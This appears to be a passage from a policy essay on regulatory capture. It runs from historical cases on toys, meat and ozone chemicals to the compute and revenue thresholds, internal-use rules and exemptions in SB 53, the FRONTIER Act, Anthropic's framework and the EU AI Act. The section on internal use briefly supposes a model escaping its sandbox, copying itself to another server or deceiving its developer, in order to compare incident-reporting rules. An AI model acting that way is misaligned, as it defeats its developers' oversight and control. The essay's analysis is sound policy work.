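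Mattel's best-documented request was for an exception to testing by outside laboratories. It spent $1 million on federal lobbying in 2007 and pressed hard for the exception, according to *CPSC Exempts Mattel from Toy Testing Requirement*, a law firm's summary of Associated Press reporting. The law included an exception that let manufacturers ask the regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), for permission to use their own laboratories for the "third-party" tests, as The Toy Book explains.

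To qualify, a company's laboratory needed accreditation under the international standard for testing laboratories and had to show that the parent company could not influence its results, according to In Compliance Magazine's *CPSC recognizes 'firewalled' Conformity Assessment Bodies*. The commission approved Mattel's request in August 2009. According to the law firm's summary, the approval covered seven laboratories and made Mattel the first company to get this status, though others had applied. In April 2010, the commission approved two more Mattel laboratories after concluding that they would protect consumers at least as well as an outside laboratory, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported.

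Small makers had no such option in practice. Testing could cost hundreds or thousands of dollars for each toy model, and the law applied equally to people who made small batches from wood and cotton, as Reason's *Plastic Politics* (2009) complained. If a test costs $1,000, it adds $10 to the cost of each toy train for a workshop that makes 100, but only a tenth of a cent for a company that makes a million. The rule raised rivals' costs even before Mattel received permission to test its own toys.

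Congress had required outside testing because parents could no longer rely on manufacturers to check themselves, yet the first company to win an exception was Mattel, whose recalls had helped to create the law. Mattel's toys still had to pass the same tests for the same chemicals, and a well-run company laboratory may be as accurate as an independent one. But approving a laboratory for its technical competence and a promise of independence does not completely answer Congress's concern, since its staff still work for the company whose toys they are testing.

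In 2011, about three years after the law passed, Congress gave small makers some relief through Public Law 112-28, which allowed easier testing for small batches. Mattel had obtained its exception within about a year of the law's passage. The rules still burdened small businesses, and in August 2020 the commission was again asking what testing cost them, according to CPSC's *Regulatory Flexibility Act Review of Testing and Labeling Regulations*. Outside testing remains the general rule, according to GAO (2026), the investigative office of Congress.

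### Meat, 1891 and 1906

Meat inspection is the hardest of the four cases to explain with a single account, because historians disagree about who wanted it. In the 1880s, a few large Chicago packers began shipping cheap refrigerated beef around the country. Local slaughterhouses lost business, and farmers feared the power of the companies that bought their cattle. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection and Antitrust* (Libecap 1992) ties the Meat Inspection Act of 1891 to those fears. On this account, local slaughterhouses and farmers asked for the law, which was originally aimed at the large packers.

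Libecap also doubts that bad beef was the real reason. In a passage that Mises Wiki's *Meat packing* quotes, he finds no evidence of a major health problem from eating beef at the time. If he is right, the small slaughterhouses used a safety argument to protect themselves from a cheaper product. Small companies can do this too, although critics of regulation usually suspect large ones.

According to the economist Patrick Newman, the large packers, whom their enemies called the Beef Trust, mostly lobbied defensively and had hostile proposals amended until the result helped them. The government paid for inspection, and the large packers received more of this subsidy than smaller firms did, although inspectors also cost them money by condemning animals.

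Newman argues that the 1906 law increased the large packers' subsidy and imposed compliance costs that drove smaller competitors out of business. In Newman's account, this advantage lasted until the depression of 1920 and new technology weakened the Chicago companies. Taxpayers paid for the inspectors, and Newman thinks the law also raised prices for consumers.

Federal inspection covered meat sold across state lines or abroad, so a slaughterhouse that sold only within its own state was exempt. This helped the smallest local businesses, but a small packer that wanted to sell in the next state had to comply with the federal rules, like the company just above a revenue threshold in the earlier example.

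Newman builds on the work of Gabriel Kolko, a historian who argued that big business had wanted much of the regulation of that era. Kolko made the same argument about railroads, which Barker says was controversial at first but later accepted. But another historian, Richard Stone, says only that some railroads, and perhaps all, expected to benefit. For meat, Kolko's version is hard to accept if Libecap is right that the packers' enemies were behind the 1891 law. Newman's version fits both, because a company can oppose a bill, lose, and still shape the text.

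Politics may have influenced this literature. Newman is a fellow of the Mises Institute, which promotes free markets. Mises Wire, which also promotes them, carries an argument by the economist Murray Rothbard, who calls it a myth that popular outrage over Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* forced the 1906 law on the packers. Newman and Rothbard may well be right about who benefited, but they are not independent sources. The claim that compliance costs closed small firms needs figures from before and after 1906 to support it.

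### Ozone-depleting chemicals, 1974 to 1995

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, and spent the next decade arguing that research had not shown one.

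*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains why DuPont changed its mind. American consumers and regulators had turned against CFCs in aerosols in the 1970s, but European governments had not followed. Because of the American ban, DuPont and other US producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the global market and were left with too many factories. For more than a decade, they could not raise prices faster than inflation. DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but they cost more, so nobody would buy them while CFCs were available.

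In 1985, British scientists discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year, DuPont's scientists concluded that growing CFC production would damage the ozone layer. An industry official and a DuPont manager thought strict American regulation was coming anyway. In September 1986 the company came out in favour of international limits. DuPont (1986) said that neither the market nor regulation had given anyone enough reason to commercialise substitutes for CFCs.

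A treaty could provide the reason. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the two main CFCs, and few companies had the skill and capital to make them. DuPont later planned to meet as much as 40 percent of future CFC demand with HCFCs, one family of substitutes. At five times the price, 40 percent of the volume would bring in twice the revenue, although the substitutes also cost more to make.

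European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough. They accepted a limit on production only if it left room for some growth. The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, went further and required a 50 percent cut by 2000. DuPont was asking for a real limit, but it had wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, and it preferred the treaty to an American law that might have required faster cuts.

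In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely. Environmental groups welcomed the decision. One of their lawyers told the Los Angeles Times, "A late conversion is better than no conversion at all" (*Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*). A DuPont official later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect between the panel's report and the announcement. This may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont had made the commercial decision in 1986.

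The limits applied to DuPont's existing business, but they had gaps. Developing countries could keep using CFCs until 2010 and HCFCs until 2040, as Greenpeace complained in *Du Pont*. DuPont kept making CFCs in both rich and poor countries during the phase-out, according to Smith (1998). Small producers, especially in developing countries, could not compete in the market for the new chemicals. Governments also refused to make the large companies license their technology.

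DuPont lost control of the process after that. Electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed no cleaning, instead of waiting for DuPont's substitute. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and legislated an eventual ban on the most widely used HCFC. By 1992 the United States had moved its deadline for CFCs up from 2000 to the end of 1995, which DuPont itself had encouraged. Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 treaty a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution, and gives much of the credit to the revisions that followed. A company's preferred rule can therefore become stricter than the company wanted if governments keep the power to revise it.

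### Where the exemptions were

| Case | Where the lighter treatment came from | Who benefited | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | A cut-off date, and a list of flavours that left out menthol | Makers of existing cigarettes, especially menthol | Makers of new products and clove cigarettes |
| Toys | A procedure for approving company laboratories | Mattel, and others able to run such a laboratory | Small makers who paid for outside tests |
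| Meat | The limit to interstate and foreign trade, and public payment for inspection | Local slaughterhouses and, by Newman's account, the large packers | Taxpayers, and small packers that sold across state lines |
| Ozone | Later deadlines for poor countries and for substitutes | Large companies able to make substitutes | Small CFC producers, and users who paid higher prices |

None of these provisions named a company, so searching the tobacco law for "Philip Morris" or the toy law for "Mattel" would not show who gained. It is more useful to list what was on sale on a law's cut-off date, or to ask who could afford to apply under its approval procedure.

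Each exemption had a respectable justification, so finding an exemption does not settle whether it was warranted. A good test is the one the WTO judges applied to menthol. They took the ban's stated purpose and asked whether the exempted product had the same harmful feature as the banned one. The exemption for existing cigarettes fails this test badly, because they cause the same diseases as new ones. The exemption for Mattel's laboratories does somewhat better, because a firewall may provide some of the independence that Congress wanted.

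Of these laws, the ozone treaty has the most defensible exemptions. DuPont argued for keeping HCFCs that did far less damage than CFCs, including one with under 2 percent of the ozone-depleting power of a common CFC, so treating them more leniently made sense, at least for a while. Developing countries got extra time for political reasons. Rich countries used more than 80 percent of the world's CFCs, but the treaty might have failed if poorer countries had refused to join. Sometimes a rule can't work without an exemption, and then the exemption should be judged by whether it ends once it is no longer needed.

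### What four cases can prove

People write about these laws because something striking happened. A law that an industry requested, that covered everyone and that worked as intended would be less likely to attract a law review article. The four examples therefore don't show how often such laws contain an exemption that helps the largest firm. If industries had asked for 100 laws, we could have the same four examples whether 10 or 80 of those laws contained one.

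A fairer test would collect requests before anyone knew how they turned out. Barker mentions that in the years before 2009, American carmakers advocated higher fuel efficiency standards and mortgage bankers asked for federal control of predatory lending. A researcher could list every such request over a decade, record who supported it and what the final text exempted, and compare the results with laws the same industries opposed.

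The comparison with laws that industries opposed matters because laws often treat existing products and factories leniently whether or not the industry asked for them, as with the pollution rules that Pashigian studied. If opposed laws contain just as many exemptions, the proposer's request does not produce them.

Tobacco allows a very small comparison of this kind, because Congress has legislated on it repeatedly. Glantz and colleagues describe a 1965 compromise that put warnings on cigarette packets but blocked state and local controls on advertising. In 1970 health advocates worked with the tobacco companies to take cigarette advertisements off television and radio. This also ended the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been required to carry in reply, which had influenced viewers more than the advertisements had. The only success that Glantz and colleagues call unequivocal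 is smoke-free flights, which Congress imposed in stages from 1988 over the industry's fierce opposition.

This record supports more suspicion of bills that tobacco companies endorse. But it covers only one industry, which a federal court found had deceived the public for decades, so it would be unfair to be as suspicious of every company that asks for a rule. For other industries, the four cases are more useful for learning where to look for exemptions than for predicting how often they will occur.

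## Working out which companies a proposal covers

People saw that the cut-off date in the tobacco law was not neutral when they asked which cigarettes were on sale that day. Anyone can check an AI proposal in the same way before it becomes law, because its scope depends on a few definitions and numbers, usually near the front of the text.

1. Copy out the definitions word for word. Note every "and" and "or", the period over which the text counts money, and whose money it counts.
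2. List some real companies and some invented ones. Include awkward cases, such as a rich laboratory with nothing to sell or a subsidiary of a much larger group.
3. Run each company through the definitions and write down which duties it would have.
4. Look at the companies that drop out. Ask whether their models are less dangerous or the companies are only smaller, then find out who can move the thresholds and in which direction.

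The invented companies are useful because a law is usually still in force when new companies appear, and because outsiders rarely know how much compute a real developer has used.

### The thresholds

The compute thresholds are powers of ten: 10²⁵ FLOP is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10²⁶ is ten times as much.

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June, a set of recommendations mainly for the US federal government. The framework is meant to cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, but its recommended test uses compute and money as stand-ins for capability. A developer is covered if it exceeds the compute threshold and at least one of two money thresholds.

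California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold, but most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) states that the others must still publish a transparency report on each model, whatever their revenue.

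Summaries can omit this lighter tier. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules and commitments, describes SB 53 as covering only developers above both the compute and the revenue thresholds. A reader relying on that summary would wrongly conclude that a startup with a very large model had no duties in California. The paper also puts the law's starting date a year too late.

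The federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. It has three tiers:

- All frontier developers would publish a transparency report on each new model and report serious safety incidents.
- Large developers would also publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for a yearly audit.
- Very large developers would also hire a government-licensed evaluator to assess their risk controls at least every six months.

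Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, after taking it from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee vote that month and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The numbers here come from the July text, so they could change.

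According to CSIS, New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, ended up with the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois lawmakers passed their own bill, SB 315, shortly before the federal draft appeared. SB 315 requires an outside evaluation and places duties on evaluators as well as developers. The EU's AI Act classifies models rather than companies. It has a low threshold for basic paperwork and a higher one for testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity.

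| Text | Training compute (FLOP) | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10²⁵ | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending |
| SB 53, lighter duties | Over 10²⁶ | No test |
| SB 53, heavier duties | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | Over 10²⁶ | No test |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Over 10²⁶ | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months |
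| FRONTIER Act, very large | Over 10²⁶ | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over 36 months |
| EU AI Act, basic duties | At least 10²³ | No test |
| EU AI Act, heaviest duties | At least 10²⁵, or designation by the regulator | No test |

### Four invented companies

Suppose four companies have each had the same revenue and spending every year for three years. All their revenue comes from AI, none belongs to a larger group, and all of them offer their models in Europe.

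| Company | Training compute | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | Anthropic's framework | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | $15 billion | Covered | Heavier duties | Very large | Heaviest duties |
| B | 2 × 10²⁶ | $30 million | $1.5 billion | Covered | Lighter duties | Large | Heaviest duties |
| C | 4 × 10²⁵ | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Heaviest duties |
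| D | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $300 million | $600 million | Not covered | Lighter duties | Large | Heaviest duties |

Company A is the established leader, and every text gives it the heaviest duties available. The others show where the drafters disagree.

Company B has a large model, rich investors and hardly any customers. Anthropic's framework treats it the same as A because B spends more than $1 billion a year. SB 53 gives it only the lighter duties because the law's threshold depends on revenue, not spending. Over 36 months, B has $90 million in revenue and $4.5 billion in spending, which makes it "large" under the FRONTIER Act. To be "very large", it would need more than 55 times as much revenue, even though its model took two-thirds as much compute as A's.

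Company C earns a lot from models slightly behind the frontier. The two American texts with a 10²⁶ threshold don't cover it at all, but Anthropic's framework and the EU's law do. So a company earning $2 billion a year could have no duties under SB 53, while Company B, which earns $30 million, has some.

Anthropic's text, by contrast, covers C and leaves out D, although D's model took three times as much compute. D would have to earn another $200 million a year, or spend another $400 million, before the framework applied to it. Leaving D out is hard to defend if compute is a fair proxy for danger. The cost of compliance is a weak justification, since the $10 million a year in the earlier example would be 3.3 percent of D's revenue and 1.7 percent of its AI spending.

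The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold for a large developer averages out at about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of SB 53's, although the Act's dollar figures look high. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, called the bill a targeted approach aimed at "the handful of companies" at the top. That description fits the top tier well, but the main limit on the middle tier is the compute threshold, so the tier will grow if training at that scale gets cheaper.

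### What the small words do

Whether a proposal joins its financial tests with "and" or "or" can determine whether it covers a whole type of company. Imagine a laboratory that spends $3 billion a year on models far above 10²⁶ FLOP but sells nothing, because it wants to reach superhuman AI before it launches a product. Anthropic's proposal uses "or", so it would cover this laboratory based on spending alone. The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer to meet both tests, so the laboratory would remain an ordinary frontier developer however much it spent. SB 53's heavier duties would not apply to it either. This is an odd omission, since the laboratory might have one of the most capable models in the world.

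The 36-month window favours fast-growing companies. If a company's revenue is $200 million, $800 million and $3.5 billion in successive years, its total is $4.5 billion and it stays out of the top tier. Yet its revenue in the latest year is about twice the $1.67 billion a year that would qualify a company with steady revenue. AI developers tend to grow this way, so the window could give a leading newcomer an extra year or so of lighter duties.

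SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, toward a company's total. The statute, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes control exercised "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The FRONTIER Act also counts affiliates' revenue, but all three parts of its definition refer to control through an intermediary, such as a holding company. Read literally, the definition excludes a parent that owns a laboratory directly.

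Suppose a laboratory earns $10 million a year and spends $2 billion, and its direct parent earns $100 billion. California would count the parent's revenue and apply the heavier duties. Read literally, the federal bill would not count it, so the laboratory would have only $30 million in revenue over 36 months and fall outside the large tier. This is probably a drafting mistake, and a court might refuse to read the bill that way. A committee could fix it by adding the words "directly or".

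Anthropic's framework counts only AI-derived revenue, while SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count gross revenue of any kind. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales might train a model just above 10²⁶ FLOP, spend $600 million a year on AI and earn $100 million in revenue from it. Under SB 53, the chain would be a large frontier developer. Anthropic's framework would not cover it. The framework also leaves a lot of room for legal disputes over what counts as AI-derived revenue, such as whether it includes sales of groceries that an AI system recommended.

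Two further definitions determine whether the FRONTIER Act covers a company. One limits the Act to foundation models, which must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model trained solely on genetic sequences would probably fail all three conditions, so the Act would not cover it, however much compute its training used. Excluding a model that predicts crop yields may be right, but a narrow biology model could pose the kind of danger the bill is meant to prevent.

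It is also unclear whether the bill covers a small company that downloads someone else's open-weight model and adjusts it. The bill counts the compute of the original training run together with any later training "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This could mean that a ten-person startup that spends $5,000 adapting a 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model has trained a frontier model and must publish a transparency report. It could also mean that only the original developer has trained one. The sponsors surely don't want to regulate thousands of small companies, but the definition doesn't rule out the first reading.

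### Who can move the thresholds

A threshold that is sensible in 2026 may be a poor one in 2029, so it matters who can change it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security may "by regulation increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but the bill gives no power to lower them. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years to decide whether an increase is warranted.

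When using this power, the official must set each threshold at the level most likely to include developers whose activities present a catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, and must take account of advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. More efficient algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the official can only raise it or leave it unchanged.

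Suppose the compute needed to train a model of any given ability halves every year. The rate is invented, but it is not controversial that the compute needed is falling. Company A's model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A newcomer could match it with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP after one year and 7.5 × 10²⁵ after two. After about 19 months, the newcomer could build an equally capable model without being a frontier developer. If the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP instead, that would take almost five years.

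An old model may no longer be dangerous by then. If banks and hospitals have spent those 19 months repairing their software with better models, an attacker with A's old model may find little left to exploit. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because people don't become less vulnerable to a virus when a better model comes out. So for some of the risks these texts address, falling compute requirements are a serious problem even if the newcomer is well behind the frontier.

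There is a decent reason to let a regulator raise thresholds but not lower them. Fixed thresholds cover more and more ordinary companies as computing gets cheaper and prices rise, and the regulator could release those companies without being able to expand its reach. Congress would decide whether to regulate anyone new, which some people would call the proper arrangement in a democracy.

But if the official can only raise the threshold, only one side has much reason to lobby. Companies just above the threshold could ask for an increase every two years. Anyone worried about the companies just below it would have to persuade Congress to pass another law, and Congress is slow. On September 17, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The corrosive kind of capture could happen through a series of increases that each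 look reasonable. It would be better to allow changes in both directions, with a public explanation and a right of appeal for newly covered companies.

Other texts allow changes in both directions, but some take longer than others. According to a California Legislature analysis, the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update SB 53's definitions, but legislators have to make any change. Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year. It also acknowledges that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and suggests that a threshold based on capability might then make sense. The EU has the quickest method, since its AI Office can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk and apply the heaviest duties to it.

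### Small developers with dangerous models

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made the best-known complaint about size thresholds when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of compute costing at least $100 million. He wrote that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill that also leaves out those smaller models. It has the same compute threshold and adds a revenue threshold for most duties.

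Legislators have tried to cover cheap models. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released R1, a strong model that reportedly cost only $6 million. A draft of New York's RAISE Act then included distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, if their compute cost at least $5 million. New York dropped the clause, which CSIS points out would have missed any other technique that makes small models powerful. A Michigan bill instead applies to any model that cost over $5 million in compute, but only if the developer has built more than $100 million worth of models in the past 12 months, so that the experiments leading up to a cheap final run also count.

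Compute thresholds do moderately well on the WTO judges' test of whether the exempted thing has the same harmful feature as the regulated one. A model trained with a hundredth of the compute is usually less capable, though this becomes less reliable every year. Revenue thresholds do badly because revenue shows how much a company can pay and has almost nothing to do with what its model can do, so having few customers doesn't make B's model safer.

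If the law instead covered models based on what they can do, someone would have to test every model to find out whether it was covered. A university laboratory would have to pay for an evaluation even if its model turned out to be exempt. A low compute threshold can serve as a cheap first screen, with capability tests only for models above it. Regulators could also have a power, like the EU's, to designate the occasional small model that is clearly dangerous. Officials might use this power against companies they dislike, but limiting the permitted reasons and letting companies appeal would help. It would also be sensible for the money thresholds to determine who pays for the tests, rather than who has to take them.

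This answers only part of the complaint, because a hostile or careless developer abroad may ignore an American law, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. But any rule has these limits, including one that applies to everybody, so they are a poor reason to exempt the developers a government can reach.

### A toll on reaching the frontier

The opposite complaint is that thresholds penalize companies for catching up with the leaders. This is the strongest form of David Sacks and Bill Gurley's worry that regulation would protect those leaders.

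How large compliance costs look depends on what they are compared with. A company at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's large tier would have just over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. If compliance costs $10 million a year, the company would pay $30 million in that time, which is about 60 percent of its revenue but only 3 percent of its AI spending. Investors who have put $1 billion into catching up with OpenAI are unlikely to stop because of another $30 million.

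By the bill's design, every large developer it covers has already spent far more than $10 million on chips, electricity and researchers. The actual cost of regulation might be higher than $10 million, and delay could hurt more than the expense. Registration under the FRONTIER Act requires a filing and a fee but no official approval, so it shouldn't delay anyone for long.

The timetable is slightly harder on newcomers. Companies that already qualify as large when the bill becomes law get a year to publish a safety framework, register and hire an auditor. A company that qualifies two years later gets 90 days. It can predict when it will qualify from the 36-month total in its own accounts, but finding a competent auditor in three months may be difficult if there are only a few and the leading companies have already booked them. Giving every company a year would remove the leaders' advantage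 without reducing safety much, provided companies still had to file transparency and incident reports from the start.

On balance, the first complaint is more serious for the current texts, because the companies they miss could include some with very capable models. Compliance adds little to the cost of entry, since training a frontier model already cost hundreds of millions of dollars when the texts were written. That would change if training costs fell sharply and the thresholds stayed the same. A $10 million compliance bill would be a real barrier to a company that could reach the frontier for $20 million.

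### When a threshold catches only the proposers

Applying the texts to real companies is harder, because developers seldom publish their training compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates it from outside. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, Epoch tracked three models above 10²⁶ FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. CSIS concludes that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That seems too low, because Epoch can count only models for which it has an estimate, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind had very likely crossed 10²⁶ by then. Still, the number of companies above the threshold was clearly small.

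If a rule binds only the companies that asked for it, simple entrenchment is a poor explanation for the request, because the rule doesn't raise any rival's costs. A critic would have to argue that the companies gain in some other specific way, such as by heading off a harsher law.

This counts for less when competitors are about to cross the threshold, so the list in the second step should include companies likely to cross it within two or three years. A rule that covers only its three proposers today, but also eight of their competitors in 2028, could still protect the proposers, although they would bear its costs in the meantime.

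Anthropic's proposal is more open than SB 53 to the criticism that it burdens rivals. Its compute threshold is ten times lower, and on Epoch's figures about 18 models would exceed it instead of three, though the money tests would exempt some of their developers. The proposal would cover C, a profitable rival just behind the leaders. A company that wanted to burden such rivals would choose a low threshold, but so would a company that sincerely expected dangerous models to need less compute. Anthropic gives that expectation as a reason to revisit the threshold later. We therefore can't infer the motive from the low threshold alone.

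The money tests are slightly more informative. Anthropic's text exempts D, which already trains a larger model than C and may be growing fast. A company trying to hold back challengers would want D covered. The text does cover B, which an entrenched leader would want to burden, but a safety campaigner would want B covered just as much. Overall, the proposal's scope looks more like an attempt to regulate well-funded developers near the frontier than to keep small ones away from it.

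The companies likely to lose from a badly drawn threshold are also poorly placed to complain. CSIS found that largely the same companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, had advised legislators on all the frameworks it compared. These companies know their own compute, revenue and plans, so they can tell immediately how a proposed threshold would affect them. A future B or D may not exist yet, so legislators have to imagine such a company and work out for themselves how the text would apply to it.

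## Checking which activities and harms are left out

A law can cover a company without covering most of what the company does. Company A, the hypothetical market leader, has the heaviest duties under every text, but some of those duties begin only when it releases a model, and most concern only a few kinds of harm. The quickest way to find these gaps is to look up the verb that triggers each duty, such as "deploy", and the phrase that limits it, such as "catastrophic risk", and read how the text defines them.

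### Models used inside the company

Before customers get a new model, the developer's staff may already be using it to write code or run experiments, often with access to the company's systems. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Neither requires a transparency report on a model that stays inside the company.

They cover internal use in other ways. SB 53, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would allow a different schedule only if the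 government agreed. Both put these duties only on large developers, so under SB 53 a laboratory with a huge model and little revenue would only have to report incidents.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a single model | When outsiders get it for use | When outsiders get it for use | At general release, if it is more capable or has weaker safeguards |
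| Regular report on internal use | Every three months, confidential | Every three months, confidential | Every six months, public, for "substantially riskier" internal models |
| Loss of control counts as an incident | Only with death or injury | Always | Only with death or injury |
| Outside evaluator examines internal use | Not required | Required for very large developers | Required where relevant to the risk report |

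Anthropic asks for more openness about internal use than either law requires, since the public could read the risk reports it proposes every six months. But the developer would decide which internal models are substantially riskier than those it sells, and a model that staff began using just after one report might not be reported for six months. The outside evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and could object to an omission.

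Anthropic's proposal is narrower than SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act on limited releases. It would require a system card, a report on a single model, only when a developer offers the model for general access. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count a release to any outsider, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. CSIS notes that Anthropic gave its Mythos model a restricted release in April 2026. Read literally, the proposal would not require a system card for a release like that, although the next risk report would cover the model.

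The definitions of an incident differ even more. A model might escape from its test environment and copy itself to another company server without hurting anybody. Under SB 53 and Anthropic's framework, this loss of control would not be reportable unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would give the developer 72 hours to report it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm, and interprets the bill as covering any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox.

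California does not require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights, even by a foreign government, unless the theft results in death or bodily injury. Anthropic's proposal and the FRONTIER Act would both require developers to report the theft itself. According to Kelley, Subramanyam pushed for new language on containment after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so at least one sponsor thought even the federal text needed strengthening.

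The argument for lighter duties on models kept inside the company is mostly practical. Developers train many versions that they never sell, and publishing a report on each would take a lot of work and reveal their plans to competitors. The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, argues that if developing a system for internal use puts a company on the AI market, then Walmart is an AI company. A high compute threshold removes most of that problem. For the risks these texts address, the argument against lighter duties is stronger, because a model can be stolen or evade control before it is released.

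Rules that apply only once a model is released can also favour the leading developer. A developer that uses its best model to speed up its own research gets much of the model's benefit without selling it, while a smaller rival that needs revenue has to release its model and comply. Requiring developers to report regularly on internal use reduces this advantage without making them publish a document for every unfinished version.

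### Government and military use

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both exclude the "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's framework does not mention this exclusion, but a footnote recommends a definition in line with SB 53's. A legislature that followed this recommendation would probably copy the exclusion.

The exclusion matters because many other duties depend on the definition. Suppose a federal agency lets a model run a cyber operation without supervision, and the attack spreads to hospitals and kills 60 people. If the operation was lawful, the developer did not have to consider that danger in its safety framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would not have to assess it, and the Commerce Secretary could not use the bill's emergency power to stop it.

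But the exclusion does not exempt the model itself, so the developer must still consider whether the same model could help a terrorist. The exclusion does not cover state police forces or foreign armies, and it is unclear whether a private contractor's work counts as federal activity. The FRONTIER Act also treats loss of control as an incident whether or not it poses a catastrophic risk, so a developer who learned that a military model had escaped would have to report it.

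The EU's AI Act has a broader exclusion. It does not apply to AI systems that companies supply or governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If someone also uses such a system for civilian work, the Act applies to that use.

Supporters of these exclusions think elected leaders and commanders, not a commercial regulator, should decide how to conduct military operations. A senior Pentagon official made a similar argument about suppliers in Axios' *AI+ Government*, saying the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use. Military operations also involve secrets, and other laws, including the laws of war, still apply to them.

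These are good reasons to keep a commerce official away from battlefield decisions, but weaker reasons to let nobody outside the armed forces check whether a model is reliable enough for the job. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Commerce Secretary send Congress classified material about emergency orders, and Congress could receive a classified report on military uses in the same way. Otherwise, the government decides both which of its activities are lawful and whether anyone examines them.

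### Open-weight models

The EU exempts AI developers from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on their model if they publish its weights and information about its design and use under a free and open-source licence. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose a systemic risk, the category with the heaviest duties.

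That seems a sensible place to draw the line. Outsiders need less documentation for an open model because they can examine it themselves, but being able to examine a dangerous model doesn't make it safe.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have no exemption for open weights. The FRONTIER Act counts releasing a model's weights as a substantial modification, which would require a new transparency report. The gap appears after release, because a company can check its records for misuse of a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't see what people do with copies on their own machines.

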